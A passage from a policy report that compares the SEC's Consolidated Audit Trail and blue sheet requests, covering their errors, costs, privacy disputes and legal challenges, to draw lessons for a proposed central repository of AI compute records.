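The SEC also expected the CAT to help it freeze stolen money. Some fraudsters move their profits abroad as soon as their trades settle. US stock trades took three days to settle in 2012 but now take one, and regulators don't see the CAT's raw data until the second day, so the CAT by itself is too slow for this purpose.

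### Errors that lasted for years

Regulators who rely on requests also depend on each firm's software to find the right records. The SEC (2016) found that a coding error in Citigroup's software had left 26,810 trades out of the firm's answers to more than 2,300 requests over 15 years. An average of about 12 trades were missing per request, and an investigator reading any one answer had little chance of noticing. After discovering the error, Citigroup took nine months to report it or start supplying the missing data.

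Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, rather than the regulator, found most of the problems in their own reporting. The SEC (2023) counted 43 types of error at Goldman, affecting at least 163 million transactions in more than 22,000 submissions. Goldman had reported 29 of the 43 itself after reviewing its systems. The SEC's *Wells Fargo and LPL Financial Charged for Submitting Deficient Trading Data* (2024) credits Wells Fargo with reporting all but one of about 15 types. Wells Fargo's errors occurred from July 2018 to February 2023 (ThinkAdvisor, 2024).

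A firm can also pass on someone else's mistakes. OZ Management, a hedge fund manager, admitted in 2015 that it had given inaccurate trade data to four of its prime brokers, which caused blue sheet violations for nearly six years. Some errors affect the data the regulator most needs. Convergex, a broker-dealer, sent submissions with missing or faulty customer details and execution times, according to the SEC's *Broker-Dealer to Pay $2.75 Million Penalty for Providing Deficient Blue Sheet Data* (2018).

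The latest case, from June 2026, shows why the totals should be read carefully. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With SEC Over Faulty Trading-Data Reports* says at least 51.8 million transactions were affected. More than 48 million of them had a missing or wrong code for the type of transaction. The firm left out about 2.5 million trades altogether.

| Firm | Year of settlement | How long the errors lasted | Paid to the SEC |
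|---|---|---|---|
| Scottrade | 2014 | More than 6 years | $2.5 million |
| OZ Management | 2015 | Nearly 6 years | $4.25 million |
| Credit Suisse | 2015 | More than 2 years | $4.25 million |
| Citigroup | 2016 | 15 years | $7 million |
| Convergex | 2018 | Nearly 4 years | $2.75 million |
| SG Americas | 2020 | More than 5 years | $1.55 million |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | About 10 years | $6 million |
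| Wells Fargo | 2024 | More than 4 years | $900,000 |
| LPL Financial | 2024 | Several years | $900,000 |
| A large broker-dealer | 2026 | More than 5 years | $1.9 million |

FINRA sometimes penalizes the same errors separately. SG Americas paid FINRA another $1.55 million, according to the SEC's *SG Americas to Pay $3.1 Million to Settle Charges* (2020), and Goldman, Wells Fargo and LPL also settled with FINRA. The SEC's ten penalties total $32 million, less than 3% of what it imposed in September 2022 on firms that hadn't kept their employees' messages.

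Firms make mistakes in central reports too. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026) describes a FINRA case, also from June 2026, against a firm that had failed to report about 169 million events to the CAT and reported about 2.1 billion inaccurately. The firm paid a $1.1 million fine, which also covered other violations.

A central system gives regulators more chances to notice errors. Before retiring OATS, FINRA ran more than 152 checks on every order event and rejected almost 425,000 reports a day, which firms then had to correct. A fault in the software a firm uses to answer blue sheet requests can go unnoticed until somebody compares an answer with another record. Automatic checks are good at finding reports that are incomplete or don't match, but a plausible but wrong report can pass them all.

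### What investigators have done with the CAT

The SEC's most specific example is the case of Lawrence Billimek, a trader at an asset manager that handled about $283 billion. The SEC (2022) accused Billimek of telling a former trader, Alan Williams, about the firm's large orders before it placed them. Williams allegedly front-ran the orders, buying the same stock first and selling it once the firm's buying had pushed up the price. The SEC put the proceeds at more than $47 million.

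The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) gives examples timed to the minute. On July 8, 2022, Williams bought 69,000 shares of a beverage company between 10:00 and 10:32 a.m. The asset manager's funds bought at least 64,343 shares between 10:35 and 10:43, and Williams sold all 69,000 at 10:43. Williams did much the same twice more that day and made about $169,900.

SEC staff used the CAT to uncover the trading and work out how Williams had profited. Blue sheets could have listed the trades, since all of them were executed. But investigators would have had to pick the right stocks to ask about from hundreds, and then notice that one customer kept trading just ahead of another. A central database lets them search for that pattern without first naming a stock or a suspect.

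The case also needed evidence from outside the CAT. The alleged scheme ran from September 2016 to August 2022, but broker-dealers only began reporting to the CAT in 2020, so the complaint's details of trades from October 2016 must have come from other records. Trading data also couldn't prove that Billimek had passed on any information. For that, the complaint relies on phone records, including those of a prepaid phone that sent 1,465 texts in five months, all but five of them to Williams.

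The SEC also used the CAT to study GameStop, a video game retailer whose shares rose and fell sharply in January 2021 as small investors discussed them on Reddit. The SEC (2021) published its staff's report on October 18, almost nine months after the events, so central data doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The SEC later called CAT data "beneficial" for the report. The law firm Goodwin (2021) wrote that, to the dismay of many, including two SEC commissioners, the report was little more than a secondhand retelling of events.

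FINRA's examples are better evidence for central records. They involve accounts at different broker-dealers that only the customer code connected, so a request to one firm couldn't have revealed the link.

### Benefits that nobody has counted

These examples show that the CAT is useful but don't establish how useful. The SEC's 2023 statement on CAT funding mentions the GameStop report, the analysis of insider trading and several proposed rules, but gives no number of investigations, searches or alerts. A count of the cases that regulators would have missed without the CAT would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one.

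When the SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012, it postponed weighing the CAT's costs against its benefits until the SROs had submitted a detailed plan. It approved the plan in 2016. In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC's first question was what regulators needed to be able to do and whether they needed the CAT to do it. It also asked whether to replace the CAT with a different audit trail.

SIFMA's *Concept Release on CAT and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026) argues that the SEC has no reason to limit the CAT's size or scope because it gets most of the benefit and pays none of the cost. That doesn't show that the benefits are small, and SIFMA wants the SEC to run the CAT rather than close it. The CAT is now the only source of order data across all the markets, partly because FINRA retired OATS in its favor. Closing it without a replacement would leave regulators with less data than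 they had in 2020.

A compute regulator could easily avoid this uncertainty by recording from the start whether each investigation began with a search of central records, a tip, an inspection or a company's own report. After a few years it would know how many cases had started with a search, and it could check whether a request to a single operator would have found those cases.

### The whale in the swap data

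Central records of swaps are a second test case, and at first they worked badly. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or whether a company defaults on its debts. Banks traded swaps privately, and before the 2008 financial crisis regulators had little idea who owed what to whom. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required firms to report their swaps to central databases called swap data repositories.

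The CFTC wanted to find positions large enough to threaten the market. A famous example came in 2012, when JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Other traders called the JPMorgan trader in London who made the trades the "London Whale". Firms began reporting credit index swaps around the start of 2013. On March 19, the date GCN (2013) gives, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia told an audience of securities lawyers that the agency's staff could not find the London Whale in the data. The search should have been easy, because everybody already knew whose positions they were. Reporting had started only after the losses, which may have made the trades harder to find, but O'Malia blamed the quality of the data. Compliance Week's *Big data is the commission's biggest problem* quotes him as calling it "not usable in its current form".

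The CFTC had told firms what data to report but not what format to use, according to Finextra's *CFTC computers crashing under weight of new swaps data*. The CFTC's rules required more than 1,000 fields for each swap, and O'Malia said that none of the agency's programs could load the data without crashing. The data covered only thousands of swaps a day, compared with the CAT's hundreds of billions of events.

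More than a year after reporting began, the CFTC still couldn't use the swap data repositories to measure risk across the market, as O'Malia admitted in WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data*. He was more hopeful in Energy Risk's *CFTC has ‘turned the corner’ on swap data mess, says O’Malia*, but the data was still full of inconsistencies.

The number of records is therefore a poor guide to how hard a repository will be to use. A compute repository with a few thousand large jobs a year could fail in the same way if each operator described its chips, customers and utilization differently. The eight-field record described earlier would be much easier to standardize than 1,000 fields, though regulators and researchers would probably keep asking for more fields.

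### Which of these problems would arise with compute

With ten operators, the SEC's trouble with hundreds of requests would largely disappear, but duplicate records would remain a problem. Cloud companies sometimes rent chips from each other and rent them out again, so the owner of the machines and the seller of the service might both report the same job. A run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would then appear as 1.2 × 10^26, above the 10^26 limit. The rules would have to specify which company reports the job, or require both to use the same ID number for it.

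Central records are most valuable when activity crosses firms, as it routinely does in trading. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often a large training run uses chips from more than one operator. Such runs were probably rare until recently, because the chips had to be close together. If one run in fifty is split across operators, the other 49 are as visible in a single operator's log as they would be in a central repository.

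That figure could change once a law was in force, because a reporting limit would give developers a reason to split runs, just as banks' reporting limits give money launderers a reason to split transactions. The few who split runs to avoid the law would be the ones the regulator most wanted to find. But unrelated, honest jobs can also add up to a high total, so a search would only produce a list of customers to question. The regulator would still need requests or inspections to learn which of them had split a run.

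Many violations wouldn't appear in job records at all:

| Violation | Visible in one operator's records? | Visible in combined records? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report a large run at one site | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a large run among operators | Only if a part is suspiciously large or fast | Yes, if every part has the same customer code |
| Renting chips through shell companies | Rarely | Sometimes, if their jobs look alike |
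| Labeling a training run as something else | No, unless other measurements contradict the label | The same |
| Skipping a promised safety test | No | No |
| Concealing a safety incident | No | No |

The last two matter because they are close to what California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require. Job records could help show which developers those laws apply to, but not whether the developers comply. Blue sheets similarly omit a spoofer's cancelled orders, so collecting every blue sheet in one place wouldn't have revealed them. For safety tests, a regulator would do better with evaluators inside the company.

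Speed is a weaker argument for central records in compute than in trading. If operators had the ten business days that SEC staff allow for blue sheets, their answers would arrive in about two weeks, or 16% of the way through a 90-day run. That would leave time to intervene, provided the regulator thought to ask near the start. But two weeks is too long if someone is already using a model to attack hospitals. The regulator could set a much shorter deadline for emergencies, but it would depend on every operator answering correctly at short notice. Citigroup gave incomplete answers for 15 years even without such a short deadline.

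### When the label is wrong

A false label misleads the regulator whether it requests records or collects them in a central repository, because the operator sends the same record that it keeps for itself. OZ Management's four prime brokers illustrate the risk. If a developer tells four operators the same lie about a job, and the operators have no measurements that contradict it, their records will agree and comparing them will not reveal the lie.

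Honest mistakes are easier to find with a central repository. Suppose nine operators classify between 30% and 40% of their large jobs as training and the tenth classifies 5%. The tenth may have unusual customers, or its software may be misreading a new type of chip. A regulator with all the records could notice the difference in the first month. Without them, it could ask every operator for its percentage, but only if it thought to do so, and the blue sheet cases show that a fault can last for years when nobody asks. Regular test requests would help find such faults. The regulator could run a small job at each operator, then request the records and check whether the job appears in them.

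Central records also help when researchers find a better way to recognize training. If the repository held each job's measurements as well as its label, the regulator could apply the new method to every old job at once. With operator-held records, each company would have to reprocess its own logs, assuming it had kept them.

### When central records win

How much a repository adds depends first on what operators must check for themselves. Under the speed limit that Seferis and Fist propose, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to take three years at a single operator to avoid being flagged. If the developer used several operators and stayed just below the limit at each, the run would take:

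- 273 days with four operators;
- 121 days with nine.

No operator would flag either run for its speed, but a regulator that added up the customer's compute would see both. Central records clearly beat requests in this gap between three years and a few months. A register of large customers would narrow the gap because the regulator would know which operators to ask, but the regulator would have to ask them regularly. The gap would be wider if operators had no speed limit to enforce.

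The advantage of central records also depends on a shared customer code. The regulator must fix the format and the counting rule before the first report arrives, which the CFTC failed to do. Someone must run the searches and be able to follow them up with requests and inspections, as the SEC did with phone records in the Billimek case. If any of these conditions is missing, a regulator would probably catch more by spending the money on inspectors.

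A central index would be enough for this search. Separate job records become worth collecting when the customer code fails, as it does with shell companies, or when the regulator wants to reclassify old jobs without relying on the operators.

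## What a central repository costs to build and run

A central repository costs more the more detail it holds, and the CAT has been expensive. Its first budget for 2025 was more than four times what the SEC had expected in 2016. Some of the reasons for the high cost are specific to stock and options trading, but others would apply to compute records too.

### Two contractors and nearly eight years

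The SEC approved the CAT plan in November 2016. The SROs had one year to start reporting, large broker-dealers had two, and small ones had three. In January 2017 the SROs hired Thesys Technologies, a trading technology company, to build the database. The SROs began reporting in November 2018, a year late, and the system was still incomplete. FINRA CAT formally took over from Thesys on February 26, 2019.

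In September 2019 the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* called for the SROs to publish a complete plan for finishing the work. Broker-dealers sent their first stock reports on June 22, 2020, about 19 months after the large firms' deadline, and their first options reports four weeks later. The SROs declared the CAT complete in July 2024.

The SEC reviewed the CAT's costs, in 2016 dollars, when it approved a temporary way of funding the CAT in March 2026. FINRA CAT's system cost $58.6 million to build between April 2019 and September 2025, within the SEC's predicted range of $37.5 million to $65 million. That figure excludes the $72.8 million that the SROs had spent on Thesys' system and wrote off entirely in 2019. Together, the two systems cost $131 million, twice the top of the SEC's range.

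The SEC's comparison is fair within its limits, since the estimate was for one system, but a repository's budget should allow for the chance of paying for it twice. Including running costs, the CAT had cost just over $1 billion in 2016 dollars by the end of 2025.

### How $55.8 million became $249 million

The SEC based its 2016 estimates on bids to build the CAT. Six shortlisted bidders expected it to cost between $27 million and $135 million a year to run. After the SROs cut the list to three, the SEC narrowed the range to between $36.5 million and $55 million. Its approval order put the yearly cost of maintaining and operating the database at about $55.8 million.

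The highest of the six original estimates was the most realistic. In 2016 dollars, the CAT cost $126 million to run in 2021 and $168 million in 2024. Legal, accounting and insurance costs, which the bids left out, explain little of the difference between the bids and the actual costs, because all general and administrative costs together made up only 5% to 7% of the total.

The SROs first budgeted about $249 million for 2025, then cut that to $228 million in May 2025 and $188 million in November. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the 2016 estimate, without adjusting for inflation.

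The amount of data grew even faster than the cost. According to the SEC's concept release, the 2016 plan expected 58 billion records per trading day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many. The cost per record therefore fell:

- **Planned:** $55.8 million ÷ 14.6 trillion records = about $3.80 per million
- **Actual:** $249 million ÷ 154 trillion records = about $1.60 per million

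The second calculation divides the first 2025 budget by 2024 volume, so it is only a rough guide. Cloud fees allow a better comparison because the SROs have published fees and event counts for the same years. Cloud fees per million events fell from $1.25 in 2022 to $1.10 in 2023 and $0.88 in 2024.

The SEC attributes the cost overrun largely to the growth in trading. Citadel Securities argues that this can't fully explain it, because the budget began to fall while trading was still setting records. The SEC's figures are below, with costs in 2016 dollars.

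| Year | Running cost | Of which cloud services | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $126.1 million | $88.9 million | 202 billion |
| 2022 | $150.8 million | $112.9 million | 311 billion |
| 2023 | $148.6 million | $102.9 million | 311 billion |
| 2024 | $168.0 million | $116.7 million | 384 billion |
| 2025 | $143.2 million | $93.9 million | 562 billion |

The message counts for 2025 cover only the first half of the year. They also seem to be defined more narrowly than the 154 trillion events for 2024, which average about 611 billion per trading day.

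Up to 2024, costs and messages mostly rose together, as the SEC says. Then messages rose 46% in a year while costs fell 15%, which gives Citadel's argument some support. The SROs couldn't control how many messages traders sent, but they and the SEC could decide what the CAT did with each one.

### Where the money goes

Of the $188 million budget for 2025, about $122 million was for cloud services and $54 million for FINRA CAT's fees and expenses. The cloud spending is mainly for storing and processing the data.

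Market makers' options quotes are the largest source of data, accounting for 362 billion of the 562 billion daily messages in 2025, or 64%. A single stock can have hundreds of options, each with its own price and expiry date. When the stock moves by a cent, a market maker may update its quotes for all of them on every exchange where it trades. If it quotes 500 options on ten exchanges, that can produce 5,000 new records.

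FINRA CAT also used to process the same data several times. It linked each day's reports the next day to give regulators an early version, and again after firms had sent corrections and late records.

Storage was expensive because the plan required six years of data to be ready to search at any time. Cloud companies charge much less to store data that takes longer to retrieve, but the rules limited how much of the CAT's data could be stored that way. The plan also called for an online tool for quick, narrow searches. Only about two-thirds of the cloud fees were for the live system, and the rest were for other systems, such as those for testing.

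The published figures don't separate the cost of regulators' searches from other costs, and the SEC says it has no data that would. This makes it hard to judge whether a particular search tool is worth keeping. A compute regulator could avoid the problem by metering searches from the start.

Decisions unrelated to the CAT can also raise its costs. When the SEC allowed some stocks to trade in smaller price steps, it expected traders to send more messages and estimated that this would add $4.1 million a year to the CAT's costs.

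### What regulators gave up to save money

The first big saving came in December 2024, when the SEC let FINRA CAT stop linking options market makers' quotes to orders and trades. The SROs first estimated that this and some smaller changes would save about $20 million in the first year, and later raised the estimate to about $30 million. The CAT still collects the quotes, but an investigator who wants to connect them to trades now has to do the matching separately. About 20% of options trades involved one of these quotes.

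In September 2025 the SEC relaxed several more requirements. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reported that this was expected to save $20 million to $27 million. The SROs could delete data older than five years and move data older than three years to cheaper storage, from which FINRA CAT would restore it on request.

The SROs asked to go further that December. The Federal Register (2025) gives their estimates for the seven measures, which the SEC approved with some changes in March 2026:

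| Measure | Yearly saving in cloud fees | What regulators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data for a shorter time | $23.5–32 million | Most data after three years, and options quotes after six months |
| Stop re-processing late records | $14–19 million | Some late records may be missing from the linked order histories |
| Simplify the system behind the customer codes | $4–6 million | Little, since they keep the codes |
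| Drop parts of the quick search tool | $2.5–3.5 million | An easy way to run some narrow searches |
| Make early links only on request | $2–3 million | Routine access to linked data before the sixth day |
| Deliver the final data later | $1.5–2 million | One day |
| Stop reporting messages that exchanges reject | $0.5 million | A record of those messages |

The SROs expected to save about another $7 million in FINRA CAT's fees, for a total of $55 million to $73 million a year. The September and March savings overlap because the March order made much of the September relief permanent. The SEC estimated savings of $50 million to $70 million compared with the 2025 budget, plus $19.4 million to $24.1 million in incremental savings, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The 2026 budget includes only some of these savings. It assumes that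 the September relief applies for the last nine months of the year, according to FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*.

Early links are probably the easiest of these to give up. The SEC reports that a single run on request would cost $8,000 to $12,000 and generally take up to 14 hours. Daily runs would cost $2 million to $3 million a year, the same amount the SROs expect to save. Regulators could still request early links after a market crash without paying for them each trading day. The SROs told the SEC that they didn't need early links. The final links arrive on the sixth day, sooner than data from the old OATS system, which took eight days.

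The shorter storage period is a more serious loss. It provides about half of the savings in cloud fees, but FINRA CAT cannot restore deleted data if someone later requests it. An investigator who discovered a scheme that had lasted almost six years, like the one alleged in the Billimek case, would find only the second half of it in the CAT.

The SROs left out the two cuts that industry groups had objected to: dropping the customer codes and shortening the time for linking. Both would have reduced the central budget, but partly by moving expenses to the firms.

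The SEC estimates that without the savings since 2024, the CAT would cost $204 million in 2026 instead of $117 million to $118 million, in 2016 dollars. The higher figure assumes costs would have kept growing by 8.5% a year, as they did from 2021 to 2024. To prevent new increases, the SEC approved a spending cap. Katten's *The CAT's New Diet* explains that any change to the system that would materially raise its operating expenses now needs a formal amendment to the plan or an SEC order. Routine increases, such as higher insurance fees, don't require either.

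The SEC's proposal to take over the CAT may cut costs further. Randall reported that it would remove more than $100 million in annual operating costs, but did not give the baseline. Most of that saving has already happened if the baseline is the first 2025 budget, while the same cut to the 2026 budget would leave about $56 million, almost exactly the 2016 estimate. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the overruns on how the CAT is governed and funded.

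### The costs that firms pay themselves

These budgets exclude what broker-dealers spend on their own reporting, which requires them to collect data from their trading systems, convert it to the CAT's format, correct errors and keep up with changes to its specifications. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost the whole industry about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year after that, with broker-dealers paying most of it. The yearly figure is about 30 times the estimate for running the central database.

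Some of that spending would have happened anyway, because firms already had to report to older systems such as OATS. Firms' spending on reporting is the CAT's largest cost and the one with the least reliable figures, because nobody knows how accurate the estimate was. Citadel and SIFMA asked the SEC to survey firms again before it approved the latest funding plan, but the SEC declined because the plan wouldn't change what firms spend on reporting.

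A compute repository would have far fewer reporting firms than the Consolidated Audit Trail, but each would still have to adapt its scheduler and billing systems, and update them whenever the required format changed. A regulator that published only its own budget would leave out what firms spend on this work.

### What compute records would cost

No regulator has run a compute repository, so the figures below assume that it covers ten million AI chips and that operators file a million job records a day. The number of records is deliberately high. If the repository accepted only jobs above 10^24 FLOP, ten million of the chips in the earlier examples could complete at most about 340 such jobs a day.

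The table applies the CAT's rough cost of $1.60 per million records to several levels of detail and compares each with the CAT's daily volume in 2024.

| What operators send | Records per day | Compared with the CAT | Yearly cost at the CAT's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per job | 1 million | 0.0002% | About $600 |
| One reading per chip per hour | 240 million | 0.04% | $140,000 |
| One reading per chip per minute | 14.4 billion | 2.4% | $8.4 million |
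| One reading per chip per second | 864 billion | 141% | $505 million |

The level of detail therefore decides whether the data costs almost nothing or more than the CAT's.

The bottom figure in the table is probably too high. FINRA CAT has to link reports from different firms, while telemetry from a chip already carries the chip's identifier. A chip that runs the same job for weeks also produces very similar readings, which software can compress. But the table is based on one number per reading. If each chip reported ten measurements every second, such as power use, memory use and network traffic, the total would be 8.6 trillion numbers a day.

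The top figure of $600 a year is too low for a database of job records, because someone has to design it, secure it and search it. The CAT's customer system shows how large these fixed costs can be. It held far less data than the order database, and its cloud services cost an estimated $6.5 million to $9 million a year, but FINRA CAT's fees for it were about $24.5 million. A compute repository would also need a system for identifying customers, which might well cost more than storing the job records.

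Suppose the regulator employed 30 people and each of the ten operators needed three to handle its reports. At $300,000 per person, including overheads, the total would be $18 million a year. That is about an eighth of the $138 million a developer would pay to rent chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP at the price used earlier. The staffing figures are guesses, but even if three times as many people were needed, the whole system would cost less than half as much as the first 2025 budget for the CAT.

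The main financial risk is that the regulator would gradually ask for more data. Daily job records could become hourly readings, then readings every minute, and each step could seem reasonable at the time. Under a spending cap like the CAT's, the regulator would at least have to justify a large increase before imposing it.

### What it costs to ask instead

The cost of requests depends on how many firms have to answer and how often. In 2024 the SEC made 5,109 blue sheet requests, which took 201,605 letters to broker-dealers. Ten years earlier, before the CAT existed, it made 3,722 requests and sent 194,696 letters. The CAT has therefore not reduced the use of blue sheets, and the SEC expects more requests now that the CAT no longer collects customers' names and addresses.

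Firms have automated much of the work, and the SEC thinks a request probably costs them less than it did in 2014, though it has no figures. Dividing the CAT's $156 million budget for 2026 by the number of SEC blue sheet letters gives about $770 per letter. If sending and answering a letter cost more than that on average, the SEC's blue sheet requests alone would cost more than running the CAT. The comparison is rough because the two systems do different jobs and the SROs send blue sheet requests of their own.

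For compute, the difference in cost between a repository and inspections could be quite small. If each of the 120 yearly inspections suggested earlier took three inspectors five days, the regulator would need about eight full-time inspectors, costing $2.4 million. If every operator also needed three people to maintain its logs and deal with the inspectors, the total would be $11.4 million, compared with $18 million for the repository. Neither amount is large for an industry that spends more than $100 million on a single training run, so cost is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

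Operators could keep telemetry for a set period, and the regulator could request the few readings it needed instead of paying to store 864 billion more every day. It would want them mainly to check suspicious jobs, such as one whose label seemed to be false. One hour of readings from 8,000 chips, taken every second, comes to 28.8 million records. The full 90 days would come to 62 billion, about a tenth of what the CAT receives in a day.

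## Personal data, trade secrets and the risk of a breach

Neither a compute repository nor a program of inspections would cost the industry much, so the choice between them depends more on what a leak could expose. The CAT's critics have worried mainly about investors' personal data, and the SEC eventually agreed to remove nearly all of it. Removing personal data would help less with compute, because the customers are a few well-known companies and the sensitive information is in the job records themselves.

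### How the CAT lost its names

The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 called for each customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number, which the CAT would store separately from the trades. The SEC recounts in its order of January 13, 2026 how three decisions shortened the list:

| Date | What the SEC dropped | What the CAT could still collect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' tax numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers | Names, addresses and birth years |
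| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of people with US tax numbers | The same details for other foreigners, and companies' names and addresses |
| January 2026 | All remaining names, addresses and birth years, and companies' tax numbers | Codes and a few general labels, such as whether a customer is foreign |

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, dates the first collection of personal information to March 2023, so the CAT gathered names for about two years before broker-dealers could stop sending most of them. After the 2020 relief, the CAT was no longer supposed to collect people's Social Security numbers, but a firm could have accidentally typed one into the field for companies' tax numbers. Those numbers also have nine digits, and firms reported them in plain text.

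The 2025 relief was optional, so broker-dealers could keep sending names. The 2026 order removed the fields from the reporting format and let the SROs delete the details the CAT already held. The SROs expected the change to save $7 million to $9 million a year, after a one-time cost of about $5 million.

### The arguments over personal data

Some critics worried about theft of personal data, while others objected to the government collecting it. The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional financial firms, raised both concerns. According to the SEC, the association argued in October 2025 that the CAT's earlier collection of personal data had violated the Fourth Amendment. The association asked again in 2026 for that data to be protected, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

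The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that sues federal agencies, objects to the whole database. Its *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) calls the CAT the largest government database outside the National Security Agency and argues that Congress never authorized it. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner until 2026, made a similar case in a 2019 article, "This CAT Is a Dangerous Dog". Her long-standing objection was that the government shouldn't watch everybody's trading to catch the few who break the law.

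Robert Cook of FINRA took a narrower position, writing in January 2025 that the CAT should stop collecting retail investors' personal information, although he also said that it had extensive security controls. FINRA later told the SEC that it didn't need the names of all customers for effective oversight, because most of the benefit came from having the trades in one place. This was probably the most damaging argument against keeping the names, since FINRA uses the CAT heavily and a FINRA subsidiary runs it.

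Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, defended the original design. It told the SEC that regulators would be slower to identify manipulators if names were removed. It also argued that removing names would do little for investors' privacy, because hackers could steal the same details from banks and brokerage firms. The SEC replied that the SROs could at least control the risk from the data they stored themselves.

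The SEC acknowledged that the change had drawbacks. Its staff had found that getting a name from a broker-dealer could take materially longer than looking it up in the CAT, though the delay generally didn't hold up investigations. Regulators also lost the ability to search by name or address, and the SEC thought they might have to give up some work that relied on those searches.

Regulators still need the names, and blue sheets, the older way of getting them, are in some ways less secure. The industry group FIF warned that a single blue sheet response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers in plain text. It said it knew of no rule requiring regulators to encrypt them in storage. Blue sheets also attach those numbers to particular trades, which the CAT never did. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that exchanges had gone back to blue sheets after the 2025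 relief, so part of the risk has moved there.

### What the codes still allow

The CAT Customer ID (CCID) replaced the tax number, but FIF pointed out that the isolated database keeps an intermediate value, the TID, which firms make by applying SHA-256 to the tax number. An attacker who stole the TIDs could recover the tax numbers by hashing every possible one, which a single modern graphics card can do in about a second.

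The SROs answered that the CAT couldn't work without the TIDs. If it discarded them, it couldn't match a report to an existing customer, and each report would produce a new CCID. They also said that only a few pre-approved staff could access that database, and only temporarily. The SEC accepted this in January, but in April it asked the public whether the process needed better protection.

SIFMA's concern applies even if nobody steals the data. Once a regulator learns who is behind a CCID, it can follow that person's trading indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The New York Stock Exchange maintains that the codes pose no privacy risk because they contain no personal information. That is true of a code by itself, but SIFMA is concerned with what happens after a regulator connects it to a name.

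### Outside attackers and inside misuse

The SEC itself suffered a serious breach in 2016, when hackers used a component for test filings to get into EDGAR, the system through which companies file their reports. The agency disclosed the intrusion in September 2017. In 2019 it sued a Ukrainian hacker and several traders, alleging that they had used at least 157 unpublished earnings announcements to make at least $4.1 million. The thieves wanted unpublished business news, and a database of compute jobs would contain a good deal of it.

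The SEC justified removing names from the CAT by pointing to the growing skill of criminals, not to a theft from the CAT itself. Some of its evidence was fairly general, such as FBI figures showing that complaints about internet crime rose from 351,937 in 2018 to 800,944 in 2022, while complaints about personal data breaches rose only from 50,642 to 58,859.

The CAT's rules require users to prove their identity in more than one way and limit what they can open according to their role. The system encrypts data and logs activity, and the SROs must keep unauthorized staff from accessing the data. Nobody may use other firms' data commercially, which matters because exchanges compete for orders. In August 2020 the SEC proposed stricter security, including secure workspaces for most analysis. In April 2026 it was still asking whether it needed more rules for data that regulators had downloaded.

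Those controls do less to stop an authorized user with a bad motive. In April, the SEC asked how to prevent its own staff or SRO staff from targeting someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus", and it asked the same about blue sheets and the proposed request-and-response system. It also asked whether AI could spot misuse in the logs, and whether to publish how many people have access and what they use it for.

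A log shows who ran a search but not necessarily why. In 2019 Michael Simon, then chair of the CAT's operating committee, told a Senate committee that regulators often notice something abnormal before they know what they are looking for, so "it is very difficult up front to put in a reason why". The argument makes sense for a system that takes in billions of events a day. A compute regulator would hold far fewer records and run far fewer searches, so it could require a written reason for each search of a named customer and have an inspector general read them all. Routine searches covering every customer could run under a published rule instead.

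### The Fourth Amendment claim

The New Civil Liberties Alliance also represents the plaintiffs in *Davidson v. Atkins*, a class action that investors and a conservative think tank filed in a Texas federal court in April 2024. The plaintiffs claim that the SEC violates the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures of people's papers and effects. They say the agency seizes the financial records of every American investor so that it can search them whenever it likes, without suspecting anyone of a crime. They also claim violations of the First and Fifth Amendments.

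The best answer to the Fourth Amendment claim is that the records belong to the brokers. Under the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a company generally lose constitutional protection for the company's records of it. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records, even though federal law required the bank to keep them. Two years earlier, the Court upheld a rule that made banks automatically report large cash transactions, though it ruled only on the banks' own rights.

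The plaintiffs can reply that investigators in *Miller* had subpoenaed one suspect's records, whereas the CAT collects everybody's. The Court has also become less willing to apply the doctrine to digital data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it generally required a warrant for a week of someone's phone location records, but said it was leaving *Miller* in place.

In June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about geofence warrants, which police use to ask a company to identify every phone in a certain area at a certain time. Texas Policy Research's *Supreme Court Strengthens Digital Privacy in Geofence Warrant Ruling* explains that the Court found a reasonable expectation of privacy in location history held by Google. In August a federal judge in Mississippi upheld a ruling against "tower dumps", in which police obtain a list of all the phones connected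 to a cell tower, according to Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional*.

Like both techniques, a CAT search for everyone who bought a stock in a particular week starts from an event and sweeps in mostly innocent people. But of the three cases, only *Miller* was about financial records. Unless the Supreme Court narrows *Miller*, the SEC seems to have the stronger argument.

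No court appears to have settled whether the CAT is lawful. The SEC asked for a pause in the case in June 2025 because its changes to the CAT might make the case moot, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*. In January 2026 the think tank asked the judge not to allow further delay, Law360 reported. Removing the names addresses part of the complaint, but the plaintiffs also object to the collection of trades, which the CAT still records under codes. The Eleventh Circuit threw out one of the CAT's funding orders in July 2025 without deciding whether the CAT itself was lawful.

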